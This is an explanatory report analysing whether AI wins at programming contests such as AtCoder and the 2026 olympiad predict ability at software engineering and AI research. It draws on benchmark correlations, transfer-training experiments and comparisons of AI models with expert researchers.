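The algorithm final came the next day and lasted seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports 8,300 points for OpenAI's system and 4,300 for the runner-up. The five problems, A to E, were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so the system had a perfect score. The runner-up must have solved A, B and D, because a total of 4,300 requires A, B and one 2,500-point problem, and no finalist solved C or E.

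The system solved A, B and C in under an hour each but needed about three hours for D. People therefore did better on a problem that took the AI longer than on one it solved quickly. A human baseline on one set of problems is a poor guide to which other problems will be hard for an AI.

Psyho said AtCoder's algorithm problems take a lot of thought and relatively little code. Thirteen months earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found that models were weakest on similar problems. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that let it use more computation during the contest. It had no internet access. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

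### Nvidia's run at the 2026 olympiad

Much less is public about how OpenAI's system worked than about the one Nvidia ran a month later. Ficek and colleagues, who built Nvidia's system, ran it on the IOI 2026 problems while the contest was taking place in Tashkent. Nearly 400 pupils from more than 90 countries and regions competed, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026), and the champion scored 498.27 out of 600.

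Nvidia started with 22,000 problems from online platforms and two decades of contests, each with test cases that a computer could run. A stronger model wrote out its reasoning on these problems, and Nvidia trained two of its own models to imitate that reasoning, one with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 550 billion. Nvidia then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, giving a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else. Nvidia kept the problems it would later use for testing out of the training data.

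These are the scores with one attempt per problem:

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, share solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before contest training | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Small, after imitation | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| Small, after reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Large, before contest training | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
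| Large, after imitation | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |

Contest training brought the small model roughly level with a model that had 18 times as many parameters. Nearly all of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the small model's IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9%. The large model gained far less from contest training, probably because it was already much better at these problems. The small model's improvement carried over to contests it had not trained on, but all three tests use the same kind of problem, so they don't measure whether it would carry over to other work.

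Repeated attempts helped the small model about as much as training did. The next table gives its scores on IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3 points. The scores for 200 attempts count the best result on each subtask.

| Small model | One attempt per problem | 200 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | 272 |
| After contest training | 291 | 461 |

Neither training nor extra attempts alone would have been enough for gold. The contest allows only 50 submissions, so Nvidia needed a way to use the 200 attempts without submitting them all.

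Its solution works in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. Software groups similar programs and picks ten that differ as much as possible, and the system submits those. The server returns a score for each subtask. The model then receives those scores and several earlier programs, chooses a subtask that still has points to gain, and tries again.

Over five rounds, the small model improved from 361 to 468 points on IOI 2025, and the large one from 344 to 502. Some of this gain would have come without feedback, since five rounds also produce five times as many programs, but 468 is slightly more than the small model would get by submitting all 200 programs from a single batch. At the ICPC, where the server only reports whether a program passed, the large model went from 9.0 problems to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. The IOI's detailed partial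 scores seem to have made the feedback more useful.

For the live run, Nvidia switched to a better model to imitate and raised the last round to 1,000 programs. It also ran the large model with less precise arithmetic, because it judged that making many more attempts would help more than making better ones. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%.

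The run could generate up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 in all. The model averaged about 84,000 tokens per program on the previous year's problems, and at that rate 10,800 programs would take about 900 million tokens. The system used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips at a time, while each pupil had one computer.

The system scored 535.4 points, 37 more than the champion. The result was unofficial because Nvidia was not a registered contestant and nobody from the IOI supervised the run. Ficek and colleagues describe it as a comparison under equal time and submission limits but with very unequal resources. After the contest, they ran their standard version five times. It averaged 522 points and ranged from 495 to 546, so the system would usually have beaten the champion but could have lost narrowly on a bad run.

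### Why contests suit AI

Contest rules limit time and submissions. They don't limit how many programs a contestant may write in parallel, because a person can only write one at a time. For an AI this matters enormously. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, then 200 attempts contain at least one correct program with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

A correct program among 200 attempts is useful only if it can be identified. Contest scoring does this within minutes, but the scoring has to be accurate. In this example, about 4 of the 200 programs would be correct. If just 5% of the wrong ones passed the tests, about 10 wrong programs would pass along with the 4 correct ones, so less than a third of the passing programs would be correct.

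Wrong programs can pass every test, even on contest problems. Li and colleagues found that 30 to 60% of the passing programs in earlier collections of contest problems were wrong, and they reduced this to 4% by adding tests. Organisers of major contests put a lot of work into test cases, and few software teams could do the same for every change they make.

The exact specification also helps, because a model can make 200 attempts from the same page of text without any of them solving the wrong problem by misunderstanding what a customer wants. Nor does missing context put the model at a disadvantage, since the human contestants start from the same page, unlike the maintainers in METR's experiment.

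### What the heuristic division tests

The heuristic final is the contest most likely to resemble research, because contestants have to decide which approach to build, how long to keep improving it, and when to drop it for another. Sakana AI argues that problems in this format require long, creative reasoning by trial and error, and that similar problems occur in logistics, factory planning and running power grids.

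AI systems have also improved at the creative part of these contests, where people were expected to do better. After the 2025 final, the contest administrator Yoichi Iwata said that the AI was faster at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity". Sakana's agent then found a method that the problem setters had not anticipated, and in 2026 OpenAI's system won on a problem chosen to favour people. These results are hard to explain by speed alone.

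The argument against reading much into these results is that a heuristic contest still has an exactly defined score, so contestants can test ideas on their own machines as well as through the server. An agent can make a lot of progress by trying hundreds of small changes, each of which may take minutes, and keeping those that raise the score. Ten hours of this requires much less foresight than ten hours of ordinary engineering, where a poor decision in the first hour may not cause trouble until the ninth, or until after the software is released.

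METR's measurements from the same summer fit this argument. OpenAI's model almost won a ten-hour contest in July 2025, but GPT-5, released the following month, had a time horizon of only 137 minutes on METR's software tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and beating finalists is a different standard from succeeding half the time. Still, it indicates that the length of a contest is not a measure of how long a job an AI can do.

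Organisers could test the argument by describing the goal in ordinary language, withholding the scoring formula and revealing the results only at the end. If AI systems kept their lead over the same finalists, their wins would be much better evidence of planning and judgment. Losing most of that lead would mean it had depended largely on access to the formula and to scores during the contest.

Even on the sceptical reading, the heuristic wins are relevant to some AI R&D. Like contestants, engineers who make a training program run faster or reduce the memory a model needs have a number to improve and can measure it quickly. An AI that beats the best heuristic programmers in the world should be very useful for that work. The wins are much weaker evidence of how well an AI would choose which experiment to run.

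## Whether contest skill carries over to other work in AI models

OpenAI's AtCoder wins would be strong evidence about AI R&D if the ability behind them also made its models better at ordinary engineering. That depends on how much of a contest score comes from general ability rather than skills useful only in contests. Most researchers who study this compare many models' scores on different benchmarks, which takes little work because the scores are already public. A few train a model on one kind of task and test it on another, which takes much more work but gives a result that is easier to interpret.

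### Why almost any two benchmarks correlate

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything because developers keep adding computing power, data and training of every kind. Scores on two benchmarks therefore rise together over time even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose models gain one point a year on a contest benchmark, and also one point a year on a benchmark of repository work, which means fixing or extending an existing codebase. Models released at the same time still differ from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each benchmark, but these differences are unrelated. If release dates *t* are spread evenly over *T* years, the correlation between the two benchmarks is

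$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + 0.5^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(t) = \frac{T^2}{12}$$

| Models released over | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.57 |
| 1 year | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 0.08 |

In this example, a model that is unusually good at contests for its time is no better than its contemporaries at repository work. Someone who collected four years of scores would still find a correlation of 0.84 and might conclude that contests are an excellent test of engineering.

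Comparing models released at the same time is more useful than comparing them across dates, but model size can still produce a correlation. Companies release small models alongside large ones, and the large ones tend to be better at both contests and engineering. Holding the date fixed also hides the effect of general ability if that ability is what has been improving over time. A same-date comparison can show whether the best models at contests in a given period are also the best at engineering.

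### The general factor across benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Models' ranking on one benchmark therefore typically predicts their ranking on a benchmark in a different category almost as well as on another in the same category.

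Epoch AI warns that release dates inflate these numbers. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and any sensible test would rank those two the same way.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis to separate the common trend in benchmark scores from what is left. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. This component is the general factor, which reflects that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on all of them.

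The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Benchmarks that test agents on office work and computer use had positive weights, while those that test video understanding and the hardest mathematics problems had negative weights. Five of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software, and that this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

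If that is right, developers can improve agentic ability and mathematical ability somewhat separately. Contest programming is closer to mathematics than to office work, so a company's models could plausibly win contests without leading in everyday engineering.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds behind the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but training a model only for contests would also make it a better engineer in the deep world and not in the contingent one.

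The choice of models also makes a strong general factor more likely. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. Few such models appear in the data, because most companies sell general-purpose products. The correlations therefore describe models trained for many things at once, and a model trained mainly for contests could easily depart from this pattern.

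### How much of the general factor is release date

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks. Krakauer warns that the order of release inflates such figures, because later models are better than early ones at everything. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted every benchmark for release date. After the adjustment, the largest factor, known as the general factor, explained 59.6% of the variation that benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, so release date explains part of that factor but not most of it. Benchmarks of economically useful work still depended mainly on the general factor.

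Krakauer also split the models by period, using the same four benchmarks in each. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven models from the next six months, and 0.43 among the four models after that, when reasoning models arrived. The decline might mean that models have become more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish this. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, which leaves little room for their scores to vary together.

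A harder test of the general factor is whether it predicts scores on a benchmark that was not used to estimate it. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tried this with two general factors per AI system, estimated from the system's other scores. The factors explained 22% of the differences between systems on new benchmarks in the paper's own data, and 39% in Epoch AI's larger table. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.47 and 0.62, similar to what the best combination of hiring tests achieves for people. Knowing that a model is generally strong does help predict how it will do on an unfamiliar test, but most of the differences between systems remain unexplained.

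### Two studies with opposite results

Two benchmark papers seem to disagree about whether simpler tests predict performance on repository work. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' scores on general and agent benchmarks. The general benchmarks covered knowledge, school mathematics and writing short functions. The agent benchmarks covered real software fixes (SWE-bench Verified), terminal tasks and simulated customer service. The correlations between the two groups were weak, and most were negative. For example, six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

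*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with its own benchmark, DSR-Bench. The benchmark tests whether models can carry out operations on data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. Contest programming is built on these operations. For example, a model might have to work out which numbers remain in a queue after a series of additions and removals.

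| Benchmark compared with DSR-Bench | Rank correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 0.97 | 5 |
| SWE-bench (repository fixes) | 0.90 | 6 |
| GSO (making software faster) | 0.63 | 4 |
| AgentBench (shopping, household tasks and others) | 0.30 | 5 |

The choice of models can explain most of the disagreement. The models that He and colleagues tested ranged from Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 0.09 out of 1 on DSR-Bench, to GPT-5, which scored 0.79. Almost any test would separate models that far apart. Qin and colleagues chose strong, fairly recent models, most of which scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and mathematics tests.

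A narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of *R* across all models, and a researcher picks models whose scores on one of them are only *u* times as spread out. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is constant, the correlation among the chosen models is

$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}}$$

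If *R* is 0.9 and the spread is reduced to a fifth, the correlation *r* is only 0.38. A sample of 12 models could easily give a value anywhere from −0.25 to 0.78, so a negative result would not be surprising. The many negative correlations in APTBench are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same few models.

The correlations in APTBench are also weak because Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants and agents, and the agent scores from the finished versions. A company that invested heavily in agent training could therefore get a high agent score even if its base model had ordinary general scores. GLM-4.5, for instance, scored below 80 on school mathematics but did as well on SWE-bench Verified as models that had scored above 92 in mathematics. This fits the contingent world, in which a developer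 has to invest in each ability.

Both papers also promote a new benchmark, and the correlations help make the case for it. Qin and colleagues wanted to show that existing tests miss something, and He and colleagues wanted to show that their test is relevant to practical work. Neither paper directly measured whether contest scores predict repository scores. The general tests in APTBench included no contest problems. In DSR-Bench, contest and repository scores each correlated with a third test, but the samples had only five and six models. The low correlation of 0.30 for AgentBench is no more reliable, since five models in random order would reach it about a third of the time.

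He and colleagues also rewrote some of the data-structure problems as stories, such as children queueing for ice cream, while generating the underlying problems in the same way. Models generally did worse on the stories. Some failed to recognise that "Another child was served and happily walked away" meant removing the first item from the queue. Contest organisers do this translation for contestants, but an engineer usually has to work out the underlying problem from a customer's complaint or a colleague's message. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such stories easily, but this experiment is more informative about contests than the paper's correlations because it isolates one difference between contests and work.

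### What repository benchmarks have in common

The case for a shared ability is stronger within software engineering. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. They gave each model a single ability score *θ* that applied to all four, and gave another to each scaffold, the program around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. An agent's chance of solving task *j* is then

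$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta_j)$$

where *β* is the task's difficulty and σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon curve. Using only results from other benchmarks and features of the new tasks, they could predict which tasks agents would solve on a benchmark they had left out. This suggests that fixing bugs, working in a terminal and speeding up programs draw on some of the same skills. Contest programming was not among the four.

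Contest wins can also depend partly on the scaffold, the software around the model. Part of Nvidia's olympiad result, for example, came from software that chose among candidate programs and passed the server's scores back to the model. Such software has little use in a codebase without comparable scoring, even if the model's own skill carries over completely.

The direct test would be to correlate contest scores with repository scores across models released within a few months of each other and run with the same tools. With eight models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a dozen or more would be better. Including small models would widen the range of scores, but researchers should then check whether the correlation holds among the large models alone.

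### Time horizons in different kinds of work

A correlation shows whether models rank in the same order on two tasks, but not how well they do either one. For example, if every model's time horizon for operating a computer were a fiftieth of its time horizon for programming, the two would correlate perfectly despite the fiftyfold gap.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares these levels using nine existing benchmarks rather than new experiments. METR measured or estimated how long people need for the tasks, then fitted a time horizon to each model's published scores. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks.

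| Kind of work | Time horizon of the best models, spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contest programming, competition mathematics, science questions, METR's software tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter |

Models have similar time horizons on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and METR's software tasks. This could be because contest skill and engineering skill go together, or because both kinds of task are easy to train on. A computer can score both, and METR warned in January 2026 that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, so gradable tasks tend to overestimate performance on real work.

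Computer use is the better test of how far general ability extends, and the models did poorly at it. The same models that could solve a programming problem that takes a person an hour or two failed at office software tasks that take a person a few minutes. In one computer-use benchmark's error analysis, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures. This seemingly minor weakness was enough to prevent a model from doing the job. Similarly, an AI doing research would need someone else to do any essential step it couldn't do, even if it excelled at most of the work.

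These figures are old by the standards of the field. Time horizons for computer use were about fifty times shorter than those for software, but both were doubling about every four months. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so computer use was about 23 months behind. On that trend, time horizons for computer use would reach the spring 2025 level for software in early 2027. The gap would stay fiftyfold as long as both kept doubling at the same rate.

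In its January cautions, METR also stressed that time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A twofold difference between contests and software is therefore meaningless, but a fiftyfold difference is probably real. The estimates also depend on whose times are used. For competition mathematics, METR estimated times for someone who would solve about 10 of the 15 problems in a selective American exam, roughly one of the top 250 entrants in the country. It noted that the best entrants would be faster, which would shorten the time horizon without any change in the AI.

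### Training on office work and testing on software

Training experiments can show cause and effect in a way that benchmark comparisons cannot, because the researcher decides what changes. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and none was software engineering. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 steps with tools.

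The model first trained by imitating 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained by reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt was the share of the task's requirements it met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
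| SWE-Bench Pro (repository work) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unlikely to be due to luck in individual attempts. The trained model solved about 42 more of the benchmark's 731 tasks than the original did. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies about 35 that only the original solved. A split this uneven would be very rare if training had made no difference. But the result comes from only one training run on one model, and a second run might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

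The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 38% before training. Its changes added 112 lines on average, down from 416. In one task, both versions converted a component of a messaging application to a new form. The original model checked that the new functions were available but did not search for other code that still used the old ones. The trained model searched for such code, updated it and ran a check. Its training had included nothing about that application, so it had apparently learned a more careful way of working.

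Ritchie and colleagues think that long, branching tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and verify its results. They present this as a hypothesis, because they did not vary the length or structure of the tasks to see which features mattered. The trained model could instead have picked up these habits by imitating Kimi K2.6, a capable agent, in those 3,000 examples. The published scores compare only the original model with the finished one, so they don't separate the effects of the two stages.

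All the authors work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The company benefits commercially from a finding that a few hundred of its expensive office tasks also improve software engineering. This interest makes an independent replication more valuable, but it is not a reason to reject the result.

The experiment shows that skill can transfer between kinds of work that look very different. But the skill that transferred seems to have been the discipline of carrying out a long task, and a contest problem gives a model little practice at that. Ritchie and colleagues also cite research by Liu and colleagues in which training transferred better from environments with longer tasks and richer information than from those that merely looked similar to the new task. If this holds generally, office work could prepare a model for engineering better than contest programming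 does, even though office work doesn't involve writing code.

Contest training can still teach useful habits. OpenAI's o3 learned to check a fast program against a slow, simple one, which is also good practice in ordinary software. But this check only helps when someone can write a slow program whose answer is certainly right.

### Training on contests and testing on software

The converse experiment would train a model on contest problems and little else, then test it on repository work. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 is a poor substitute, because those models differed in much more than contest training. The comparison needs one starting model and at least three versions of it: one without further training, one with contest training, and one with the same amount of repository training. The share of skill that transfers is then

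$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain on repository work from contest training}}{\text{gain on repository work from repository training}}$$

If contest training added 3 points and repository training added 10, transfer would be 30%. The same 3-point gain would mean 75% transfer if repository training added 4 points but only 10% if it added 30, so the gain from contest training is hard to judge without this comparison. Ritchie and colleagues did not have it, and they acknowledge that training on software tasks might have been a more efficient way to raise the SWE-Bench Pro score.

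Nvidia's smaller contest model would be a good subject, because contest training improved its contest scores so much that even weak transfer should be visible. The repository score could also fall, because narrow training can damage other abilities.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to models like the one tested. Contest problems might teach a small model some of the general reasoning it lacks, while a model that already reasons well might learn only contest tricks from the same training. The experiment should therefore include a large model too.

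### A tournament between students' programs and AI programs

Another approach is to give models that do well in contests an unfamiliar competition that is closer to a real problem. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) does this with a task from a postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each entrant writes a program that runs a delivery company with two vehicles. In each match, two companies bid for 50 delivery jobs, which are offered one at a time, and the company that asks for less payment gets the job. The programs then plan their vehicles' routes, and the company with the higher profit wins.

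Bidding well is hard because the cost of a job depends on the jobs a company already has and those it may win later. A parcel that would lose money on its own can be profitable if a vehicle is already going that way. The right bid also depends on the opponent.

Danassis and Goel entered 12 programs that students had written in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and five simple ones by members of the university's AI laboratory. Four AI models from 2025 wrote 40 more, ten each. All 57 programs played each other repeatedly, in more than 38,000 matches. These are the shares of matches that the programs in each group won, calculated from the published results:

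| Written by | Programs | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 97% | 83% | 32% |
| Laboratory (simple programs) | 5 | 74% | 69% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 85% | 73% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 61% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 61% | 31% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 71% | 28% | 5% |

Students' programs took the top five places. Of the 40 AI programs, 33 finished below a simple program that made the same bid for every job. When Danassis and Goel gave the winning student's program to GPT-5 Pro and asked for improvements, the new version finished tenth.

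At that year's ICPC World Finals, GPT-5 solved as many problems as the best student team. Its programs for the delivery task, which postgraduates had done as coursework, were good but clearly worse than the best students' work. Matching the best team in the contest therefore did not guarantee first place in the coursework task.

However, the 12 student programs were selected for their strength. Eight had reached the quarter-finals of the course's own tournament, and the other four had done well against the laboratory's programs. An average student's program would presumably have done worse. Even in this selected group, seven of the 12 finished below GPT-5's two best programs, so the claim that students beat AI holds only for the best students.

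The working conditions also differed, in some ways favoring the students and in others the models. Students had two to three weeks, alongside their other courses, and could test their programs as much as they liked. The models wrote theirs in a chat, with at most one round of feedback on how the program had performed or how to improve it. But Danassis and Goel had the models fix every bug they could find in the AI programs and left the students' bugs in place. One student's program crashed in 69 of the 105 matches it lost.

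Luck also played a large part. GPT-5 wrote two programs from each set of instructions, and in one case the first won 22% of its matches and the second 75%. An agent that could write twenty programs, play them against each other and submit the best would have done much better than a typical single attempt. AI systems now approach heuristic contests this way, and they are good at improving scores like a delivery company's profit.

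It would therefore be surprising if the students still beat the models of late 2026, given that the models had a terminal, the match simulator and a few days to work. The delivery task is similar to an AtCoder heuristic problem, and OpenAI's system has since beaten the world's best at those. The main difference is that the delivery task has an opponent. A program can play very well against the rivals its author imagined and still lose to an unexpected strategy, so the score an agent measures while practising may be misleading.

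Danassis and Goel have published their code, which makes the contest fairly easy to rerun. The organisers should keep the students' programs hidden from the agents and add some new opponents, because the original results are now public. A clear AI win would show that skill at heuristic contests extends to problems with a competitor in them. The contest would still not test most of what makes a codebase or a research project difficult, since the rules of the delivery market fit on a few pages and the goal never changes.

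## Tests of AI against working engineers and researchers

The most direct way to compare AI with professionals is to give both the same work, as evaluators have done with AI research and engineering tasks since 2024. These comparisons are much closer to what the risk thresholds describe than contests are, but they use few people, and the results depend a lot on how evaluators turn those people's attempts into a baseline.

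### Research engineering tests from 2024 and 2025

METR's RE-Bench, published by Wijk, Lin and colleagues in 2024, has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. METR recruited 61 experts through its professional contacts, its own hiring process and doctoral programmes, and paid them an average of about $1,855. They made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. Each task comes with a starting program that scores 0, and an attempt scores 1 if it matches a strong solution by the task's designers.

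Whether the AI agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours are the total for several separate attempts, of which only the best counts. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained much less from extra time.

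PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), tests whether AI can replicate a recent machine-learning paper, writing all the code from scratch. Graders mark each attempt against a detailed list of requirements written with the paper's authors. Eight people who held or were studying for machine-learning doctorates also attempted the task, working part-time over four weeks, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On three papers, the best of three human attempts at each averaged 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the AI led at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

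MLE-bench, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. It compares the agents' results with the old leaderboards instead of recruiting people, so its reference population is contest entrants, even though it tests a skill that AI researchers use. In October 2024, the best agent reached at least bronze-medal level in 17% of the contests.

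The standard for a Kaggle bronze also varies with the size of the contest. The medal goes to the top 40% of teams when fewer than 250 compete, but only to the top 10% when 1,000 or more do. Many entrants are hobbyists or students. The leaders may have spent months on a single contest, while the AI had 24 hours.

All these results are for older models. RE-Bench tasks are part of the suite METR uses to measure time horizons, and by May 2026 the best models were too capable for that suite to measure well. METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour time horizon should succeed on well over half of eight-hour tasks, so the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has almost certainly gone. For PaperBench and MLE-bench, the best guide to how much has changed is a newer test by two researchers who worked on both.

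### Designing experiments while an AI writes the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets out to measure research taste, which it defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight tasks supplies the problem, so the tasks test only the ability to design experiments and interpret the results.

Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, writes all the code so that the researcher's programming skill does not affect the result. The researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A monitoring model sends the description back if it is too vague or contains code. Opus 4.8 then runs the experiment on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and reports a score on validation data, which the researcher uses to plan the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours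 of chip time or 120 hours have passed since the start. The final score comes from separate test data that the researcher never sees.

The real tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they did not use. The researcher has five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The model should predict clean text well in all nine languages, although the pool contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu.

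The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. At least two experts attempted each task. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert worked for 67 hours. A human attempt cost $9,123, including computing and pay averaging $119 an hour, compared with $282 for an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5.

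The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Each model made six attempts per task.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score, best expert = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
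| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |

The model o1, which lost to the doctoral researchers on PaperBench, is far below the experts here too. Opus 5.5 is ahead of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most relevant model to the question about contests, because OpenAI's winning system at the AtCoder finals used a comparable one. At designing experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol was probably somewhat worse than the best of two or three recruited researchers. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol's interval just includes equality and the AtCoder system had extra computation. But models of the same generation were far ahead of the world's best contestants at AtCoder and, at best, about level with good researchers at designing experiments.

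The size of Opus 5.5's lead also depends on which of the two measures in the table is used. It worked more than twice as efficiently as the best experts, but its final score was only 14% higher. Most of the easy gains are gone late in a task, so a researcher who gets there in half the time can add little to the score. The trends differ even more. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

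People and models also worked differently. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. People usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together.

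Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 official AI submissions for originality. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained an invention either: 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The tasks may not require inventions, in which case the test cannot show whether AI lags behind people at producing them.

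### The best expert or the average one

TasteVal compares an AI model's average performance with the best human attempt on each task, which is a higher bar than the average expert's performance. A simple mathematical model shows how much higher.

Suppose experts' efficiency follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling. If a typical expert works at 1, someone one standard deviation better works at 2 and someone one standard deviation worse works at 0.5. The best of two or three randomly chosen experts is then above the average by these numbers of standard deviations:

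$$m_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56, \qquad m_3 = \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85$$

Raising 2 to these powers gives the height of the bar:

| Human baseline | Efficiency, typical expert = 1 | Share of experts below it |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 1 | 50% |
| Best of two | 1.48 | 71% |
| Best of three | 1.80 | 80% |

With 24 experts and eight tasks, there were three experts per task on average. On these assumptions, multiplying a model's result against the best expert by 1.80 gives its result against a typical one. GPT-5.6 Sol's result rises from 0.59 to about 1.06, so whether it is below the human baseline or level with it depends on whether the baseline is the best expert or a typical one. Opus 5.5's result rises from 2.3 to 4.1.

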